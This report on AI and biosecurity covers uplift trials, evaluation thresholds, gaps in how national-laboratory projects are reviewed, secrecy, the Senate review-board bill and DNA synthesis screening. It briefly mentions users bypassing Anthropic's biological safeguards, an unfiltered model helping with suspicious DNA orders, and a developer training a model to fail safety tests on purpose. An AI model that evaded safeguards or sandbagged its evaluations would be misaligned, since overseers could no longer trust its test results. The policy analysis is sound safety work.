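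The need for tacit knowledge probably slows beginners down without stopping all of them. It protects less against a small team than against a lone beginner, because a team can include someone who already has the skills. Robots could weaken this protection further by doing the manual work.

### Deciding what counts as uplift

Researchers can reach different conclusions from the same data unless they agree on how much improvement matters. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, proposed a rule for deciding this and tested it on an Amazon model before the model was released. They recruited 527 people with limited scientific training to write plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Specialists marked the plans without knowing which had been written with AI help.

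Under the rule, AI gives "material" uplift only if it improves a score by at least 10 per cent of the scale and by more than chance would explain. It must do this both when people write a plan from scratch and when they revise one they wrote without AI. In biology, the model did not meet the rule on any measure, although the specialists rated 19 per cent of the AI-assisted plans as containing expert-level instruction.

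The test sets a high bar for finding material uplift. An AI model that improved every plan by 9 per cent of the scale would count as having no material uplift, and so would one that was excellent at writing new plans but poor at revising old ones. Amazon also chose the threshold that its own model had to stay under. Still, the test was much more useful than a company's general impression, because Amazon set the threshold before it saw the results and the model could fail. The model did fail in the radiological field, and Amazon then retrained it, updated its filters and tested it again.

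Gupta and colleagues evaluated written plans that nobody carried out. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, warn against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests, computer tasks and laboratory work. They recommend measuring several abilities separately, including finding information, planning, physical work and recovering from failure. A model might triple someone's score at finding information without improving their pipetting, and an average of the two effects would not accurately describe either.

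Time is a bigger obstacle to such trials than money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and whose researcher Luca Righetti helped run the trial. Developing a major biology test for AI costs a comparable amount. But four people worked on the trial for over a year, and the companies launched four new models while it was running. No company would delay a release that long, and SecureBio recently had about three weeks to test one of OpenAI's models before its launch.

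Righetti suggests running a large trial about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests still predict what people can do. If a trial revealed a problem, the company could tighten the safeguards on a model it already sells. It could not do this for a model that people have downloaded, because it can no longer change their copies.

A fair control group is also becoming harder to find. Few people now work without AI, so a group that has only a search engine resembles fewer and fewer real users. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoided this problem by giving some people an older model and others a newer one. People using the newer model, Claude Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that others reached in eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6. The task was to speed up a piece of software, but the design would suit biology too. It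 would measure how much a new model adds to what people already have, but not how much AI has added in total.

The more serious gap is that Los Alamos and Active Site both tested beginners, while the partnerships mainly give AI to trained scientists. Chan and colleagues point out that a modest improvement could matter more for skilled people with good equipment. They also single out insiders, who can get around identity and access checks that would stop a stranger. A malicious biologist at a national laboratory is much less likely than a malicious stranger on the internet, but would start with most of what the Active Site participants lacked. Testing experts, as OpenAI promised to do in 2024, would have been a better guide to that risk.

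Studying experts is harder, as Righetti acknowledges. They are expensive to recruit, and success is difficult to define when the aim is to make something new. The research could also be dangerous, since a convincing test of whether AI helps experts design a new threat might produce such a threat.

### What newer models change

The models in the Active Site trial were the best available in the summer of 2025 but are now far behind newer ones. The Hindustan Times reported that by May 2026 the latest models, working alone, scored about twice as high on the virology troubleshooting test as beginners with AI had. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that ruined participants' plans. The newer models also handle badly worded questions better, which matters most for beginners because they often don't know what to ask.

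Current models still have weaknesses in laboratory work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five leading models the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the scientists should do next. The models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next step. The best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 per cent of the marking criteria. After a one-sentence hint, the models often showed that they had the knowledge they needed.

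Reilly and colleagues work for Gamow Labs, a company with an interest in this kind of AI, and 20 tasks is a small sample. But if their result holds up, it suggests that an experienced scientist, who can supply the hint, may gain more from current models than a beginner. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, reports similarly mixed results on 100 routine tasks. GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at interpreting raw laboratory data, but it still fell short in some areas.

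None of these tests shows what a beginner would achieve in a laboratory with a 2026 model. Better advice should raise the success rate on tasks such as assembling DNA, where wrong advice was much of the problem. It may help less with tasks that people understand but cannot yet perform reliably.

After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected only 7 per cent of AI users to finish the core tasks if Active Site repeated its trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. These forecasts may be too low, because the forecasters knew about the failures but not how many came from mistakes that newer models would stop making. When asked to suppose that a repeat found that 25 per cent of people succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, the forecasters raised their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent.

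## Who weighs the benefit against the misuse risk, and is that enough?

Even if uplift could be measured perfectly, someone would still have to weigh a project's risk against its benefit to decide whether it should go ahead. When a national laboratory uses a restricted AI model in research on a dangerous virus, several organisations each make part of that comparison, but no rule requires any of them to consider the model and the experiment together.

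### One drug project, judged in pieces

The Livermore team wants to build ten virus variants and design an antibody that works against all of them. Suppose it ranked the mutations with GPT-Rosalind-6, using OpenAI's trusted access.

| What is at stake | What could happen | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|
| The benefit | Patients get a drug that the virus cannot easily evade | The lead scientist and the laboratory's review committee, then the independent review body and DOE |
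| Misused access | An approved user asks the model for help with something outside the project | OpenAI and the laboratory's account administrators |
| Leaked results | The ranked list of mutations reaches someone who wants the virus to resist treatment | The laboratory, and a journal if its editors choose to ask |
| A dangerous intermediate | A live variant that defeats the existing drug infects a worker, or a thief takes it | The laboratory's committees, then the independent review body and DOE |

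Comparing the benefits and risks is much harder than listing them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the drug has a 10 per cent chance of reaching patients and would then save 200 lives, an expected benefit of 20 lives. Suppose also that publishing everything adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of an outbreak that kills a million people. The expected loss is 10 lives, so the project looks worthwhile. If the real chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is 100 lives and the project looks reckless. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so whoever estimates it largely decides whether the project looks worthwhile.

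The team can improve the balance without knowing the number. If it publishes the antibody and holds back the list, it keeps most of the benefit and removes much of the danger. It could also test the antibody on harmless particles that carry the mutated protein. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports that some researchers think safer substitutes could deliver many of the benefits of risky experiments, while virologists warn that they often miss how a virus infects, persists and provokes a response in the body. A harmless particle can show whether the antibody binds but not whether a resistant virus would still spread, so a reviewer has to ask which of those the team needs to know.

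The U.S. government tells scientists to consider informational and technological risks as well as biological ones. But its 2026 policy gives no method for weighing these risks against the benefits and leaves the review body to write its own criteria.

### Does anybody see the whole project?

OpenAI sees the applicant, the stated purpose and what its monitoring detects, but it does not ask for the federal reviewers' decision. The independent review body sees the experiment and the plan to make it safer, but nobody has to tell it which model the team used or which safeguards OpenAI had relaxed. From October 2027, the company that sells Livermore its synthetic DNA will have to check the customer and the sequence, but it will know little about the rest of the project. Outside testers such as SecureBio examine the model before release and do not see the laboratories' projects.

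Livermore comes closest to weighing the benefit against the misuse risk. Its administrators decide who may use the model, and its committee assesses the experiment. But no rule requires the administrators and the committee to consult each other, and Livermore also wants the drug. Gillum and colleagues cite research showing that high-status lead scientists often resist safety requirements, which makes it harder for a committee of their colleagues to refuse them.

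Each side may also assume that the other has done the checking. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that people in drug companies have their own protocols for dangerous biological material, so "we can piggyback on those protocols", according to the Financial Times article in The Irish Times. That is sensible for freezers and protective suits, but such protocols were written with organisms in mind, and a laboratory committee might just as easily assume that the AI company had checked the model.

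The experiment's reviewers see the live variant, which is the most immediate physical danger in this project, so I think the gap matters less than it looks, with one exception.

Neither review covers the ranked list of mutations, because OpenAI has already approved the user and no experiment has begun. The first person with a duty to ask whether the list is dangerous is therefore the scientist who requested it.

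Small changes would close the gap. The risk assessment could include a page that names the model, the level of access, the safeguards the company switched off and who keeps the records. The review body can already ask for additional information, so it could request that page without a policy change. OpenAI could ask applicants to confirm that their committee had seen any project involving a pathogen.

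### Strong tools for defenders, and how access leaks

OpenAI's argument for giving defenders capable AI tools is strongest where attackers can already get comparable ones. Some models that anyone can download can be used to disguise a DNA order, so refusing to help the people who build screening software would mostly hinder them rather than attackers.

One objection is that people can get around access controls. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that people had bypassed the biological safeguards on its models, including those that block users in certain regions. Anthropic did not claim that these "working scientists" meant any harm. Supporters of trusted access can argue that the scientists would have had no reason to evade the safeguards if they had had an approved route. But someone with worse intentions could have used the same methods,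 and the company would have had trouble telling the two apart.

National laboratories are among the safer places to start because they already vet their staff and control their computers. The risk grows as partnerships extend to universities, start-ups and foreign partners, each with its own administrators and careless users.

Early access to a restricted model helps defenders only if they can put it to use before others catch up. Software that screens DNA orders might take months to build, but an antibody drug usually takes years, and by then other developers may well have released models as good as the restricted one. Early access is therefore easier to justify for screening and detection than for drugs, unless the laboratory can show that the model removes a bottleneck in drug development.

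### Conflicts of interest

OpenAI decides whether its own models are dangerous, and it earns money by selling them. Livermore wants to keep the models its scientists rely on. DOE owns Livermore and pays for much of its work. It also leads the Genesis Mission's push for more AI in science and is one of the funding agencies that must set up the review body.

The companies have a good answer to the criticism that they assess their own models, because only they can supply a model before its release or with its safeguards removed. SecureBio was able to find that an early GPT-6.2 Astra would help with suspicious DNA orders because OpenAI had given it a version without filters. No outsider could have found this in time by using the public product.

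This shows that companies have to take part in the testing, but not that they should judge the results. Drug companies run and pay for their own trials, and a regulator decides whether the evidence is good enough. The United States has no equivalent regulator for AI, and Congress has passed no law that creates broad powers over AI development. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic itself proposed in June 2026 that developers should test for catastrophic risks, publish what they find and answer to a government agency. OpenAI offers up to $50,000 to anyone who finds a universal way round ChatGPT's biological safeguards. This brings in outside testers, but OpenAI still writes the rules and decides how to respond to what they find.

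The government's review body must publish its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. The 2026 policy does not define a conflict, so a member whose laboratory receives free credits from OpenAI might honestly report none. The body is also less independent of the government than of the scientist, because funding agencies create it and may ignore its advice, and the White House has final clearance over every agency's plans for carrying out the policy. This is a reasonable outside check on a university's grant application, but when a federal weapons laboratory applies, the government is reviewing its own work.

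### Secrecy and information hazards

Some secrecy is justified. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), by RAND researchers, sets out a way to decide how much. A reviewer scores a finding from one to five for the probability of harm and from one to five for the impact. Together, the scores place it in one of four categories, from no risk to critical risk. High-risk work may continue with limits on publishing its methods or data, and in rare cases the institution stops the project. Livermore's list of mutations would score low on probability and very high on impact, so the work would probably be allowed to continue with some results held back.

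Test results can be hazardous too. *Response to DOE RFI on the Frontiers in AI for Science, Security* (Hanke, Hopkins and Cicero, November 2024) warns that a detailed evaluation of a biological model could give attackers a "misuse roadmap". Even a short statement that a model can make a virus more transmissible might attract people who would misuse it. The response adds that a developer who knew the test questions could train a model to fail them on purpose and then present it as safe.

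But secrecy also prevents outsiders from correcting a wrong threshold, a scoring error or a bad judgement, because they never see it. The earlier US policies on dual-use research had this problem. Atanda and colleagues describe reviews under those policies as slow and opaque, and say few projects went through them. They also admit that self-regulation, which their own framework relies on heavily, can fall short.

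The 2026 policy makes the problem harder by treating confidential business information the same way as information that might compromise national security. The review body must keep both out of its annual report. Excluding security information protects the public from dangerous details, but excluding business information could protect a company from embarrassment if a laboratory found that the company's model had given alarming advice.

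Federal reviewers could publish that a review took place, who did it, how long it took, which kind of risk it considered and whether the project changed as a result, without revealing how to make anything dangerous. SecureBio did something similar when it published how often OpenAI's model refused suspicious requests without printing the requests.

### Fast reviews of the government's own work

The 30-day expedited review leaves most of the decisions to one department. The department chooses the project, requests the fast review, judges that the benefits exceed the risks, receives the advice and then decides whether to fund the project. It must consult two White House officials, who work for the same president.

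Speed does matter. Three months of paperwork would have been a poor reason to delay a vaccine during the 2026 Ebola outbreak in central Africa, and it would be a poor reason to delay an antibody if a resistant strain were already spreading in hospitals.

That argument covers only declared emergencies, and declarations are public and open to question. A request on national security grounds needs no declaration, and the annual report could leave the project out for security reasons. A weapons laboratory's project could therefore get a quick review, requested by its own funder, without the public knowing.

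The policy could keep urgent work moving quickly while avoiding most of the danger. The review body could give its advice on urgent work within 30 days and complete a full review while the work continued, with power to recommend a halt. It could also publish how many fast reviews each department had requested. An enemy would learn almost nothing from these counts, but Congress could see if one department had started to use the exception routinely.

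### How secret biodefence looks from abroad

Other governments also judge this work, with much less information. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological agents of types and in quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes, so whether an agent is legal depends partly on its purpose. Livermore could lawfully make a small amount of a drug-resistant virus to design a better drug, but the same virus would be illegal in a weapons programme. A foreign intelligence service that learned of the virus would know only that an American nuclear weapons laboratory had made a virus harder to treat.

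In September 2001 The New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment, and that defence officials planned to make a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had developed. Officials said the projects were defensive and legal, and they may have been. Critics answered that the United States would have called the same work a violation if it had found another country doing it.

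The convention has no inspectors who could settle such an argument. The United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001, partly because it thought inspections could expose biodefence and commercial secrets. Governments are supposed to exchange yearly declarations about their biodefence programmes, but many do not. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system.

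The case for secrecy is serious, because a full description of a biodefence project could reveal to an enemy which drugs fail and what each detector misses. But AI makes secret work harder for outsiders to check. A computer can hold thousands of designs for dangerous agents without any vials for an inspector to count, and a rival state that hears about restricted models at weapons laboratories has little way of finding out what they do there.

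American reviewers are not well prepared to consider this. The 2026 policy contains one general sentence about treaty compliance. Arms control is not among the 13 fields of expertise that the review body must cover, although the State Department may contribute information. Adding one arms-control specialist would be an easy start. DOE could also invite foreign scientists to see an unclassified antibody project, much as France invited foreign experts to one of its biodefence laboratories in 2013. Britain could do the same, because a civilian non-profit like its AI Biosecurity Lab can admit visitors more easily than a military laboratory can.

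### What Johns Hopkins told DOE

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave DOE a fairly complete plan before the Genesis Mission existed. DOE had asked for advice on an earlier programme, Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology, which also aimed to build scientific AI models from the laboratories' data. Hanke and colleagues recommended that DOE start from the outcome it wanted to prevent, a pandemic, then identify the model abilities that could lead to one, and then the data that could give a model those abilities.

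They proposed a two-part test for data. A dataset is highly sensitive if it concerns a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, or that scientists could modify to do so, and covers a dangerous subject such as transmissibility, immune escape or resistance to treatment. Measurements of how a pandemic-capable virus evades an antibody would meet both parts. Livermore would then keep them off public websites and let outside researchers apply for access. Most biological data would not meet both parts and would stay open.

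They advised DOE not to let anyone use its resources to build a model likely to create pandemic-level risks unless a formal process had found that the benefits outweighed them. Even then, the department should not publish the model. For testing, they asked DOE to:

- set risk thresholds before evaluating a model, and tie each threshold to a safeguard;
- avoid confirming a dangerous ability with a dangerous experiment, and use a harmless substitute;
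- test models in combination with other models, robots and laboratories, because two safe-looking tools may be dangerous together;
- work with specialists who have access to classified information, since a non-expert can't tell whether a model's advice about a weapon is correct.

They also wanted a standing forum where AI companies, government and independent experts could share sensitive findings, with security clearances for some company staff.

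DOE does not appear to have answered this advice in public, and only parts of it resemble current practice. Its sample agreements require a safety assessment for high-risk models, but only before release, and the partners do the assessment themselves. The Genesis Mission Consortium brings companies and laboratories together, but DOE describes it as a way to gain resources and form partnerships, and states no role for it in sharing warnings about biological risk. Companies, which had already begun to use thresholds, have adopted the idea more than DOE has.

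Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025), lawyers at the Institute for Law and AI, argued in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* that the mission gave the government a good reason to finish three overdue biosecurity rules: a new policy on dangerous research, a new policy on DNA orders and a strategy for work without federal funding. The White House has since issued the first two. An interagency group is supposed to explore the third but does not seem to have published a strategy.

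Sokhansanj and Arnold also asked what happens when a private scientist combines a federal model with privately funded experiments. If a company with no federal money did this with Livermore's finished antibody model, the conditions Livermore attached to its release might be the only control specific to that work.

### One board with a binding vote

The *Risky Research Review Act*, a bill that Republican Rand Paul and Democrat Gary Peters introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2025, would bar agencies from funding high-risk life sciences research without approval from a board of people outside those agencies. The Life Sciences Research Security Board would have nine members: an executive director, five scientists, two national security experts and a biosafety expert.

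The bill deals with several weaknesses of the current system. The board could review classified research, and its members would get the necessary clearances. Agency employees could not try to influence a decision about research their agency funds. The government's ethics office would check members for conflicts of interest. No more than four members at a time could be current or former employees or subcontractors of DOE or four other bodies with a stake in the work. Two congressional committees could see the board's records. The president could remove a member only for specific reasons, and would have to explain them to Congress.

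Under the bill, board members must not have been federal employees in the previous three years, but scientists at Los Alamos and Livermore work for contractors. A biologist could perhaps leave Livermore one week and join the board the next, unless the board's own ethics criteria prevented it. The bill also has no rule on ties to AI companies, though the board would write conflict-of-interest rules that could cover them.

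The bill might cover some AI work that the 2026 policy leaves out. It defines dual-use research by the knowledge the research could provide, and it counts bioinformatics as life sciences research. A computer project to design a more transmissible flu virus could meet that definition, although a scientist might argue that a digital sequence does not "involve" a pathogen. The board would settle the dispute, because the bill gives it the final say on definitions. The board still would not review the choice of model or the terms of access.

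The Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* and the Texas A&M Bush School's *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025) both support an independent authority. The first argues for taking the final say on risky grants away from NIH, and the second proposes a single independent framework for the safety and security of early-stage research. The main argument against a board is that nine people and a staff of 25 could become a bottleneck for useful work, especially if high risk is defined broadly. When Gillum and colleagues brought 45 biosafety and research professionals together in October 2024 to discuss the policy then about to take effect, participants expected institutions to interpret the same text differently, whereas one board would at least produce a single interpretation.

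The Senate's homeland security committee sent the bill to the full Senate in September 2025 without changes. It does not appear to have moved since, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. A similar bill reached the same stage in the previous Congress (*Senate Report 118-264*) and went no further.

### Screening every DNA order

The proposal with the widest support is mandatory DNA screening, which applies at the step where a design becomes physical. The June 2026 open letter calling for it, reproduced in the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), has backing well beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. The heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also signed it, as did executives of DNA companies and scientists who disagree about much else. The letter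 describes the evidence on AI and present-day biological threats as "genuinely mixed" and argues that screening makes sense whatever one thinks of AI.

DNA suppliers have a commercial reason to want the law. Jason Gammack, who runs the supplier Ansa Biotechnologies and signed the letter, explains in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that voluntary screening costs money and sometimes means turning down a sale, which a less careful competitor can then take. Requiring all suppliers to screen would remove that advantage.

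The White House policy of 5 November 2026 requires synthetic DNA screening only for buyers with federal life sciences funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports in Chinese that scientists quoted in *Science* welcomed the policy but pointed out its limits. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said an attacker could split a dangerous sequence into short pieces and order them from different companies. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worried about benchtop DNA printers already in laboratories, because the policy covers only new printers and merely encourages manufacturers to buy back old ones. She also noted that scientists can alter a pathogen without ordering a new genome. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that the standards agency would get enough money for the work it must do quickly.

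Record-keeping partly addresses split orders. The letter asks suppliers to store the sequences they make, so that investigators could trace a threat even if no single piece had looked suspicious. These records would help after an attack and might deter one. Preventing an attack would require suppliers to compare orders with each other, which raises awkward questions about customers' commercial secrets.

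An American law would also leave the problem of foreign suppliers. About 34 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis companies are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which proposes putting screening on the agenda for AI talks between the two governments. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026), who co-wrote the Johns Hopkins advice to DOE, thinks access to the American market could partly solve this problem, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to meet American standards. She also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. That is a real possibility when the companies asking for regulation already run their own screening systems.

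Congress is considering two bills. The Senate bill, S. 3741, from Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would have the commerce secretary require suppliers to screen orders and customers. It would also order a review of all federal biosecurity powers and a plan to fill the gaps, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The review could matter more to the national laboratories than the screening, because it could examine why no official has to see both the experiment and the model. The House bill, H.R. 10197, is narrower. Both were still pending in mid-November, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, although the letter's signatories had asked for a law in this Congress.
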